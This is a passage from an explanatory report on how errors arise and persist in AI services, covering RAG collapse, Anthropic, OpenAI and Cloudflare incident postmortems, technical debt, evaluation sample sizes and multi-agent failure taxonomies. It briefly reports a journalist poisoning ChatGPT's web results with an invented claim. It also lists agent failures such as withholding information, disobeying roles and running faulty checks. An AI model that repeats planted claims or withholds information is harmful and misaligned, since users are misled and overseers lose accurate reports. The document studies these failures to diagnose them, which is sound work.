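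The articles' rankings were partly justified, since 67% of the articles were correct, compared with 52% of the original pages from which GPT-5-nano had written them. When the researchers used deliberately misleading articles instead, these made up 19% of the top ten results with a keyword search and almost none with a ranker based on a language model. That model could presumably recognize many of the false claims, which the agents in the invented internets could not do from memory.

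In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had a model answer a question ten times from real web pages, turned one of the answers into an article, and added it to the pages the model could retrieve. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds. They called a question "collapsed" when all ten answers named the same things or were paraphrases of one another. Across 1,528 simulations of this kind and two simpler kinds, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the version with a real search step, the share of collapsed comparison questions rose from 2% to 77% for GPT-5.2 Chat. A control without the model's own articles did not collapse.

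When asked for the best Twitch streamers, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different answers. After five rounds of the version of the simulation that replaces one source at a time, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. Different streamers remained when the researchers reran the simulation, so the result depended partly on chance. A streamer the model happened to leave out of one answer could disappear for good.

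Collapsed answers are not necessarily wrong, and many of these questions have no right answer. The simulation also added no new human writing, and the researchers fixed the supply of AI articles, so it doesn't show how fast such text would multiply on the web. The web already has plenty of it. Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing firm Graphite, ran an AI-text detector on the pages ChatGPT cited when answering their questions. It classed 38.9% as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Detectors make mistakes, and the figures do not show how many pages came from ChatGPT's own answers.

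### What retrieval corrects

Without retrieval, a model can use only what it learned in training. The twelve models that Ahmed and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on long-settled medical reversals but did worse on recent ones, with GPT-4o at 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 87%. When given an up-to-date document, the four open models tested followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. Because models follow documents so readily, an outdated page is harmful but also easy to fix. Once the shop replaces the page and updates the index, the next customer can get the right answer without the model being retrained.

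Stating in a document when it stops applying also helps. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same piece of old guidance with a date before or after it expired, and the date alone changed few answers. When the text stated the expiry, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases.

Deployed chatbots with web search often do well. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that leading models answered over 90% of well-formed questions about emerging news correctly, which they could hardly have done from training alone. In a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries shown above search results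 did worse.

Retrieval gives poorer results on subjects that few people write about. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users his invented claim that he was a champion hot-dog eater. It also describes tests by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy 151 brands. Sites that impersonated retailers or sold knockoffs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Results were worst for smaller brands and for questions about a brand's regional websites. A search about a small brand may find only a few genuine pages alongside the fake one, whereas a search about a famous false story can find many debunkings.

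Citations make errors from bad documents easier to trace than errors in a model's weights. If several customers get the same wrong returns period and every answer cites the same page, the shop can check that page. But a citation shows only where a claim came from, and a wrong answer with a source may look more trustworthy than one without.

Tracing an error to a document also helps less when the operator does not control that document. A shop can delete its own outdated page, but a company whose chatbot searches the web can only block a false page or rank it lower, and publishing a correction leaves the original in place. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, and several models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published articles on those claims.

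## What have routing, cache and configuration faults done in AI services?

Routers, caches and settings don't contain facts as documents do, so a fault in one can spoil answers on any subject. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, all had such faults in 2025, and Anthropic had more in 2026. Anthropic and Cloudflare published reports that give dates, causes and sometimes the share of requests affected. These details help show whether the damage grew because the faults copied themselves or for some other reason.

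### A broken router at the launch of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, a router chose which version of the model answered each prompt. The technology news site VentureBeat listed four versions (regular, mini, nano and pro) and an optional thinking mode for harder tasks. The router's autoswitcher stopped working on launch day, so hard questions presumably went to versions that answered quickly with little reasoning.

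Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the fault the next day in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). He said the autoswitcher had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He did not give the cause, the number of affected requests or the reason testing had missed the problem. Many users noticed the problem quickly because they were comparing the new model with the ones they knew.

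OpenAI had the router working again by the following day. It also adjusted how the router chose between models, and promised to show users which model was answering and make it easier to turn on thinking manually. Plus subscribers could go back to the older GPT-4o.

Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, covered the anger that followed, but the broken autoswitcher can explain only part of it. OpenAI also adjusted the router's decisions, which suggests that some were poor even when the router was working. Axios (2025), in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, also attributed some of the disappointment to the company's own promises.

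### Misrouted requests at Anthropic

In the same month, Anthropic had a routing fault that lasted much longer. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes it and two overlapping faults. On August 5, 2025, some Claude Sonnet 4 requests started going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming option with a context of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

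On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more ordinary requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. If traffic was steady, that hour misrouted as many requests as twenty hours at the earlier rate.

The share of requests misrouted also depended on where a customer bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, on Google's Vertex AI. A Vertex AI customer would have had good reason to doubt complaints from people using Anthropic's own service.

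Even on Anthropic's own service, some users were harmed more than others because the routing was "sticky": once a server had handled a request, follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each, and 0.8% of the requests go to the wrong server. If the router chose a server afresh for each request, about a third of the users would have at least one misrouted request, and most of those would have only one. If it kept each user on a single server throughout, eight users would have all 50 requests misrouted and the rest would have none.

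The actual incident fell between these extremes. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. Sticky routing also made retrying less useful, because a second attempt would probably have reached the same wrong server.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try out the system themselves and release changes to a small group first. None of these checks caught the fault. A benchmark would probably struggle to detect it because the effect on the score is so small. On a 500-question test where the model normally scores 80%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by 0.64 percentage points, even if every misrouted request failed. Chance alone typically shifts the score by about 1.8 points. The test would also have to run on the live service for its requests to pass through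 the router. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations there continuously.

Another reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a line with a syntax error may see the error message, fix the line and pass the test. The evaluation then records a success, although the user has waited longer and paid for the extra steps. The formula for long tasks represents this recovery as the repair rate r, and here it hid a fault from the evaluations. It probably hid less from a user stuck on the wrong server, because the mistakes that user saw were not isolated.

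Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. Some complained in early August, but the company could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also slowed the search, because they limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not reported.

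Anthropic deployed corrected routing on September 4, 30 days after the fault began. It had rolled out the fix to its own platforms and Vertex by September 16, and was still rolling it out to Bedrock when the report came out.

### The workaround that hid a compiler bug

The other two faults affected how TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, turned Claude's output into text. On August 25 Anthropic deployed a bad setting to its TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

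Anthropic reacted fastest for its largest model, Claude Opus 4.1. According to a notice that Willison quoted at the time, the model's quality was degraded for 56.5 hours, until Anthropic reversed a software rollout early on August 28. Judging by the dates, this was the same fault that continued to corrupt Sonnet 4's text until September 2, when Anthropic identified the bad setting and removed it. Anthropic then added tests for unexpected characters, which are much easier to detect than a slightly worse answer.

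The third fault went back to December 2024. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one, usually at random from the more likely tokens. Claude is too large for one chip, so several chips must work together to find the most likely tokens. Anthropic's engineers discovered that the top token sometimes disappeared when the random choice was switched off, even though the model should always have picked that token in this setting.

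The cause was rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, for example, are equal in the 16-bit format but different in the 32-bit one. Different parts of the calculation could therefore give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround.

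In late August 2025 they deployed new code that removed the disagreement. They believed this had fixed the root cause, so they took out the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut is supposed to be inexact only about unlikely tokens, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

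The bug was hard to reproduce because its behavior changed with what ran before or after it, and even with whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. User reports then led it to the bug in Opus 3, a larger model. On September 12, Anthropic reversed the change there too and added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway.

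The lasting fix was to replace approximate top-k with an exact calculation. Anthropic had used the approximate version because exact top-k was once too slow, but discovered during the investigation that this was no longer true. Engineers had removed the workaround as part of a correct repair, and restoring it would have brought back the old behavior without fixing either problem.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

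Six months later, Anthropic again had three problems in quick succession, this time in Claude Code and two related products. The API, which developers use to reach the models directly, was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a setting, a cache-handling bug, and a line in the system prompt.

A setting in Claude Code controlled how much Claude reasons before it acts. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium had produced only slightly worse results on most tasks, with much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company added notices and made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. It restored the higher default on April 7.

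The software worked as Anthropic intended in this case, so "fault" may be too strong a word for what the company calls the wrong tradeoff. But a default can affect as many users as a fault does. Most users kept this one, although any of them could have undone the change with one command.

The cache bug was subtler. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context so that the model can see why it made each edit. To save money and time, Anthropic also stores the processed context in a cache between requests and discards it after a period of inactivity. Users who returned to a session after more than an hour therefore had to wait while the system processed the whole context again. On March 26, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning when these users returned, which made the context shorter and the restart cheaper.

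The deletion was supposed to happen once, but the bug repeated it on every later turn of the session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the bug deleted even the reasoning for the current task. Claude kept working but became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also changed the context, so it no longer matched the stored version and the system had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

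The bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so quick tests did not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran on an internal server, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it fixed the bug on April 10, after 15 days.

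Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code from other projects, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. The engineers already knew there was a bug to find, so this is only weak evidence that such a review would have prevented the incident.

Anthropic added the line to the system prompt on April 16, when it released Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. The line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line included. The company withdrew the line on April 20.

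InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls the three changes overlapping, though only the first two were active at the same time, from March 26 to April 7. None was active between April 10 and April 16. A user might have had one problem, then two, then none, then a different one, depending on the model and how long a session had been idle. Taken together, the complaints made it look as if Claude was getting worse in general.

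Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and releases risky changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. Employees who use a different version can't run into all the bugs their customers have.

### Summaries of summaries in Codex

The cache bug removed too much from the context. OpenAI found a related problem in its coding agent, Codex, when it investigated complaints in autumn 2025. When a session grows too long for the context, Codex replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that performance fell as a session went through more compactions.

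Each new summary could include an older one, so a detail lost from the first summary was missing from all the later ones. If each compaction had a hypothetical 90% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail would have a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of surviving five of them. The chance would stay near 90% if each summary could draw on the original text. To fix this, OpenAI changed compaction to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that recommends starting a new conversation.

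The share of sessions that used compaction had also been rising, which by itself could have led to more complaints.

### Cloudflare's file of duplicate entries

The fault that did the most visible damage involved a different kind of machine learning model, which Cloudflare uses to score how likely a website request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it considers. Because bots change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

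At 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The program that builds the feature file queries this database for a list of columns. The query didn't specify which part of the database to use, because the program's account could list the columns of only one part. The new permissions let the account list the columns of another part as well, which filled the file with duplicate entries.

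The software on Cloudflare's servers allowed at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The bad file exceeded the limit. (Cloudflare's summary describes the file as having doubled in size, but doubling 60 would have stayed well within the limit, so the list must have grown more than that.)

The bad file affected two versions of the proxy, the software that handles each request, in different ways. The new version crashed, and visitors to the affected websites saw an error page. The old version kept running but gave every request a plausible-looking but wrong bot score of zero. Website owners who used the score to block bots would have turned away many human visitors, while those who didn't use it noticed nothing.

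The failure was intermittent at first because Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually. A new feature file was bad only if the program generating it queried a part of the cluster that already had the new permissions. The network recovered when it received a good file, then failed again five minutes later if the next one was bad. Once the whole cluster had been updated, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

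Engineers often release a change gradually to limit the damage if something goes wrong. The gradual release gave little protection here because a single updated part of the database could produce a file that then went to every server.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline (its main text puts the start at 11:20). Finding the cause took much longer. A system that repeatedly fails and recovers can look as if it is under attack, and Cloudflare had recently seen a series of large attacks. Its status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. By 13:37 the engineers were working to restore an older feature file. At 14:24 they stopped the creation of new feature files, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again.

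After Cloudflare fixed the file, its dashboard slowed down a second time between 14:40 and 15:30, because a backlog of people was trying to log in and failed attempts led to more attempts. All services were back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. It plans to check the files its own systems generate as strictly as it checks data from users, and to add more switches for turning off a feature across the network.

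### Notices from October 2026

More recent incidents are less well documented. *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026), from the outage tracker Pingoru, reports that OpenAI was investigating a problem with its GPT-6.1 Sol model on October 13, 2026. The problem affected ChatGPT's Work mode and four ways of using Codex. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into three of the company's API services.

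Several products that fail together probably share a cause, but these first notices gave no cause. "Degraded performance" can mean slow or failed responses rather than worse answers. The notices show little except that such incidents still occur with current models.

### Did these faults compound?

The eight faults with a known start and end can be set side by side.

| Fault | Reach | Time until a fix | Effect on later requests |
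|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 router | Not published | Part of a day | None reported |
| Claude routing | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, then up to 16% | 30 days | Follow-ups tended to reach the same wrong server |
| Claude text corruption | Some requests to three models | 2 to 8 days | Wrong text could stay in the conversation |
| Claude token selection | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and perhaps Sonnet 4 | 9 to 18 days | Wrong text could stay in the conversation |
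| Claude Code reasoning default | Most users of two models | 34 days | None reported |
| Claude Code cache bug | Sessions that had been idle for an hour | 15 days | Reasoning stayed lost for the rest of the session |
| Claude Code brevity prompt | Users of three models | 4 days | None reported |
| Cloudflare feature file | Most core traffic | About 3 hours | Repeated logins added load |

Most of these faults had a wide reach, and six of the eight lasted for days or weeks. Their harm mainly accumulated as error rate times traffic times detection delay. None of them is known to have copied itself. Cloudflare's bad file reached machines all over the world, but every copy came from the same program, and a new bad file did not depend on the previous one, so replacing the file at its source ended the failure. If each server had built its file from another's, engineers would have had to clean them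 all.

The jump from 0.8% to 16% in Anthropic's routing fault, which looks more like growth than anything else in the table, happened because a second change sent more traffic through the fault. The compiler bug also did its damage only after engineers removed the workaround. Infrastructure faults can multiply one another's effects in this way, making the harm larger than the first fault alone would suggest. But this does not make the harm keep growing, and the routing fault could not have gone from 16% to 100% unless somebody changed the system again.

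Some of the effects did feed back into the system. Anthropic writes that its cache bug "compounded", because a message sent at the wrong moment deleted even more of the reasoning. Codex's summaries lost information in a similar way. In both products, an early loss could make later steps worse, much as mistakes do within a single task, but a new session started without the damage. Cloudflare's logins come closest to compounding across users, since failed attempts led to more attempts and more load, which slowed the dashboard for 50 minutes until Cloudflare increased its capacity.

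These cases can't show how often infrastructure errors copy themselves. Companies tend to publish reports on failures that many customers noticed, so the cases leave out faults that nobody has found and most of those that an engineer fixed within minutes. But if infrastructure errors usually grew by copying themselves, a routing fault that ran for 30 days in a service with millions of users should have shown some sign of it.

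Neither of Anthropic's reports measures how the effects of faults persist through the files that Claude Code writes in users' projects. Reversing a change on Anthropic's servers does not alter those files, so bad code that Claude Code wrote in March 2026 may still have been there in May, when a repaired version read it as the starting point for new work.

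## Why are faults around a model hard to notice and trace?

In several of those incidents, users noticed the fault before the company's tests detected it, and engineers then took days or weeks to find the cause. Software engineers had an explanation for such delays long before language models. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared a shortcut in code to borrowing money. The shortcut saves time at first, but later changes to the code take longer until somebody cleans it up. Engineers call the unfinished cleanup technical debt, and the extra work in the meantime is the interest.

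Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning adds its own kinds of technical debt, because data shapes a model's behavior as much as code does. A compiler can list the code a program depends on, but few tools at the time did the same for data. The paper draws on experience at Google and contains no measurements. Its well-known remark that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code is only illustrative.

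### Six ways in which connections hide a fault

A model mixes its inputs, so changing one can change how it uses the others. The paper calls this "changing anything changes everything." Suppose a shop adds the age of a customer's account to its fraud model and retrains it. The model may then give less weight to delivery addresses and miss fraud it used to catch by address. A fault can therefore have wider effects, because a change meant for one behavior alters others. Prompts can have similar effects. Anthropic found that a line about brevity lowered an evaluation score.

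A correction cascade begins when a team patches a model's output instead of fixing the model. Say the shop's delivery model predicts three days for islands where parcels take five, and a second model learns to add two. When somebody fixes the first model, the second still adds two, so the shop tells islanders to expect seven days. The original error has become harder to repair because repairing it causes a new one.

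Undeclared consumers are systems that read a model's output without the team that runs the model knowing. If the shop's support agent logs a reason for every refund, the purchasing department may start using the log to decide which kettles to stop ordering. A wrong reason then reaches purchasing too. The error is also harder to repair, because the team that corrects the agent doesn't know to warn purchasing.

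Some inputs come from another team or system that can change them at any time, which Sculley and colleagues call an unstable data dependency. Even correcting an input can cause errors. If a supplier has always listed its parcels as 10% too light, a model that predicts shipping costs will have learned to compensate, and it will overestimate once the supplier fixes its scales. Detection takes longer because the supplier sees nothing wrong, and the people who see the wrong costs have made no change that would explain them. Cloudflare's outage, which began with new database permissions, followed the same pattern. Using a frozen copy of the input prevents such surprises, but the copy can go out of date.

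In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. Of the six mechanisms, this is the one that by definition feeds a system's effects back to it. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Each learns from visitors' clicks and also changes what they click on. Neither team's records show the whole loop, so a slow drift can continue for a long time before anyone explains it.

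Configuration debt builds up in settings, which can take up more lines than the code in a mature system. Engineers often treat settings as an afterthought and don't test them as they would code, so errors in them take longer to detect. In one of the paper's examples, the system logged an input incorrectly from September 14 to 17, and anyone who later trains on that data has to know about those four days.

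### Data cascades

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) collects first-hand accounts of such faults from interviews with 53 practitioners in 2020. The practitioners were in India, the United States, and East and West African countries, and worked on projects such as cancer detection and credit assessment. The paper defines a data cascade as a series of compounding events in which a problem with data causes harm later.

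Of the 53 people, 49 (92%) had encountered at least one cascade and 24 (45.3%) had encountered two or more. The worst cascades went unnoticed for a long time, in some cases two to three years. The type that was slowest to surface, reported by 54.7%, arose when a system trained on clean data was used in the physical world. For example, when wind or rain moved a traffic camera, the model stopped recognizing violations. Models for eye disease that had been trained on clean images failed on images with specks of dust.

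The percentages are consistent with the paper's breakdown by region, but they are shares of participants, not projects. Most participants had worked in AI for years, so a high share is less surprising than it sounds. The researchers also found participants partly through referrals and relied on what they reported. "Compounding" here mostly means that a problem passed from one stage of a project to the next and became more expensive to fix, not that it multiplied.

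### Who notices first?

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analyzed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitors also had a higher false alarm rate in generative AI services, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Generative AI incidents took 72% longer on average to bring under control.

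Part of the gap probably reflects the age of the services, since nearly half were still in development or preview. But the gap also exists because some faults don't trigger an error message, and that won't change as the services mature. In 14.5% of the serious incidents, the service returned a bad answer without one, or a content filter misfired. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, also found that faulty runs often finished without a clear error signal.

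Even after someone notices bad answers, the cause is hard to identify from the answers alone. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and misuse as possible reasons for unexpected output. Worn-out graphics chips, for instance, can produce gibberish. Hardware, network and storage problems caused 27.2% of all the serious incidents, configuration problems 24.5% and code bugs 21.5%. The rest came from customers' usage and operators' mistakes. No category covers an error by the model itself, but this is weak evidence about how often models err, because one wrong answer would not normally open an incident.

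### How many test questions does it take?

A team can also look for faults by testing, but small drops in accuracy are hard to tell from noise. Suppose the shop wants to know whether a change has lowered its agent's accuracy by three points. It asks the same questions before and after. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions, which in simplified form is

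n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ².

Here δ is the drop to detect, 0.03, and v is the variance of the change in score on a single question. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real drop. Miller's example sets v to 1/9, which gives

7.85 × (1/9) / 0.0009 ≈ 969 questions.

This assumes that the test measures each question's score exactly. An agent that answers a question correctly seven times in ten will pass or fail a single attempt by luck. In another of Miller's examples, luck adds 1/6 to v for each of the two versions, which makes v four times as large and raises the number of questions needed to about 3,900. Asking each question ten times would reduce that number to about 1,260, but each version would have to produce about 12,600 answers.

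Miller's figure of 1/9 is a slip. It is meant to follow from a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' scores, which actually gives 1/12, and so 727 questions. The correction hardly matters for an agent that answers each question once, because chance variation in its answers would alone require about 2,900 questions, even if every question were exactly as hard for both versions.

A test needs even more questions when its questions are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true margin of error was about three times what a naive calculation gives. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

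If a fault spoils every answer on 1% of the shop's traffic, and the agent is normally right 80% of the time, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%. The required number of questions grows with 1/δ², so detecting this drop takes about 54,500 questions answered once by each version. An operational alarm might miss the fault too. One Microsoft monitor that Chen and colleagues describe goes off when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, so this fault would not trigger it even if every affected request crashed.

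Within the affected 1%, though, accuracy has fallen from 80% to zero. A healthy agent would get five such questions in a row wrong only about once in 3,000 tries. The shop doesn't know which 1% to test, but it could divide its traffic into 100 equal subjects and ask five questions on each. Those 500 questions would find the fault, with a 3% chance of at least one false alarm.

In 2015, Sculley and colleagues recommended monitoring each slice separately. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that all subjects are equally easy and that the fault is confined to one of them. Slicing by subject would not have revealed Anthropic's misrouted requests, because the fault depended on servers, not on what people asked.

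### Why do groups of agents fail?

After a run fails, someone has to work out why. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built MAST, the best-known classification of such failures. Six experts first read 150 logs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and the team settled on 14 types of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labeled most of a larger set of 1,642 logs from seven systems.

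| Category | Types, with their share of all failures found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps 15.7%, not recognizing that the task is done 12.4%, disobeying the task's requirements 11.8%, losing context 2.8%, disobeying the agent's role 1.5% | 44.2% |
| Coordination between agents | Acting against its own reasoning 13.2%, drifting off the task 7.4%, not asking for clarification 6.8%, restarting the conversation 2.2%, ignoring another agent 1.9%, withholding information 0.85% | 32.4% |
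| Checking the work | Wrong check 9.1%, missing or incomplete check 8.2%, stopping too early 6.2% | 23.5% |

The data can't establish that system design, rather than the model, caused the 44% of failures in the first row. Cemri and colleagues name model limitations as one possible reason that an agent disobeys clear requirements. When an agent acts against its own reasoning, that looks like an output error, yet it appears under coordination.

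A better test is to change the design while keeping the same model. In ChatDev, a system of agents that simulates a software company, clearer roles raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an added check of the overall goal raised it by 15.6. If these trials used about 30 tasks, as the main runs on the same benchmark did, the gains amount to roughly three and five tasks. These results are encouraging but, by the arithmetic above, weak evidence.

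A failure type can also be common without causing runs to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to agents that investigate technical faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so the most common type in the table is a weak predictor of failure. Wrong checks were a much better predictor, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

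The mix of failures also depends on how the agents connect. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps do not arise as coordination failures when each agent keeps its own context. Those three types make up about a fifth of the failures in the table. The claim is doubtful for repetition, because single agents also repeat steps, but it fits the idea that the architecture causes part of the problem.

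Rare types of failure take far more logs to find than common ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category but only about 81% of the detailed types, and it took 2,000 runs to find 99%. An agent misreading a tool's output was among the rarest types. A team that reads a few dozen logs will learn what usually goes wrong but may never see the rare fault it is looking for.

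### Tracing a failure to one step

Language models could do some of this reading. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether they can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. These are averages over the paper's four test conditions:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Model reads the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
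| Model reads one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The 53.5% and the 14.2% come from different methods, although *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes both to a single best method. The method that was best at finding the agent did worse than chance at finding the step. These results date from May 2025, so newer models may well do better.

Better models won't remove one limit of automated failure attribution, which is that it can only attribute a failure to a step in the log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the standard definition of the task, which is to find the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Every step in the log is an agent's output. If an agent follows a false refund rule from its memory, the method has to attribute the failure to the agent, because the rule's author isn't among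 the choices. Finding the rule requires comparing many runs or recording what the agent read in each run.

### Does "debt" predict anything?

Sculley and colleagues concede that technical debt has no strict metric, unlike a loan, which has a known size and interest rate. A team that never touches a piece of code again may never be slowed down by the shortcuts in it. A skeptic could say that "debt" is a metaphor that fits any problem in hindsight but is little help in predicting one.

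Researchers usually measure technical debt by counting code comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly." *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 477 projects, a third of them built on language models. In the language-model projects, 3.95% of comments admitted debt, compared with 4.10% in older machine-learning projects and 3.23% in ordinary software. The researchers had expected the language-model projects to contain the most debt because of their many outside dependencies.

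Even these small differences are uncertain. An automatic detector counted the debt, and when the researchers checked 377 of its detections in the language-model projects by hand, 44% were not debt. They report no such check for the other two groups. Another measure is the time from a file's creation to its first admitted shortcut. Its median was 10 days in a 2021 study of machine-learning projects, but 441 days when Selvanayagam and colleagues reanalyzed a sample of the same projects. They attribute the increase to the projects' growing maturity, but a measure of past events that changes 44-fold in four years is a poor basis for forecasts.

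Their most striking result, that developers almost never remove the first shortcut in a file, also has a problem. They report that 96% of these first shortcuts remained in ordinary software, which would be about 9,900 of the 14,805 shortcuts they found. At most a third of all shortcuts could then have disappeared, yet they give a removal rate of 56%, so the two figures must measure different things.

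The findings on how long faults last hold up better. In the language-model projects, admitted shortcuts lasted a median of 553 days, even though programmers had already noticed the problems and written them down. None of that time was spent on detection. The shortcuts also clustered around the model. Deployment and monitoring accounted for 30% of them and shared parts such as logging and settings for 24%, while alignment, which adjusts a model's behavior after its main training, accounted for 4%.

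Some of this debt is of a new kind. The researchers could classify 143 comments, of which 32 were about workarounds for other companies' model software, updates that had to wait for an outside library, or postponed tuning for particular chips. (The paper gives their share as both 22.4% and 15%, probably because the lower figure includes comments too vague to classify in the total.) *PromptDebt* (2025), which examined 93,142 Python files, found that prompts were the main source of debt specific to language models. More than half of the cases involved OpenAI's software, which may reflect its popularity more than its quality.

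Researchers have stretched the term "technical debt" further for agents. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) keeps the term useful by separating debt, which builds up when teams patch prompts, memory and tools faster than they can validate them, from the burden of a model's randomness, which remains even in a well-maintained system. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) counts hallucinations and incorrect reasoning as "defect debt." Under that definition, almost any output error is debt, so the term no longer helps distinguish errors in a model's outputs from faults in the system around it.

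The skeptic is largely right about total debt. Earlier research linked admitted debt to harder maintenance, but none of these newer studies tests whether projects with more of it give more wrong answers or have longer incidents. The individual mechanisms are easier to check. A team can count how many of its incidents began with a changed setting, as Chen and colleagues did, or list which systems read a model's output, without estimating its total debt.

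## How do recommender systems make errors last?

A recommender system chooses which products, videos or posts a person sees. It logs what the person clicks, and engineers regularly retrain its model on that log. The system's choices therefore determine its own training data, whereas the hidden feedback loops described above run between two systems. An item the system never shows gets no clicks, so it produces no evidence that its score is wrong.

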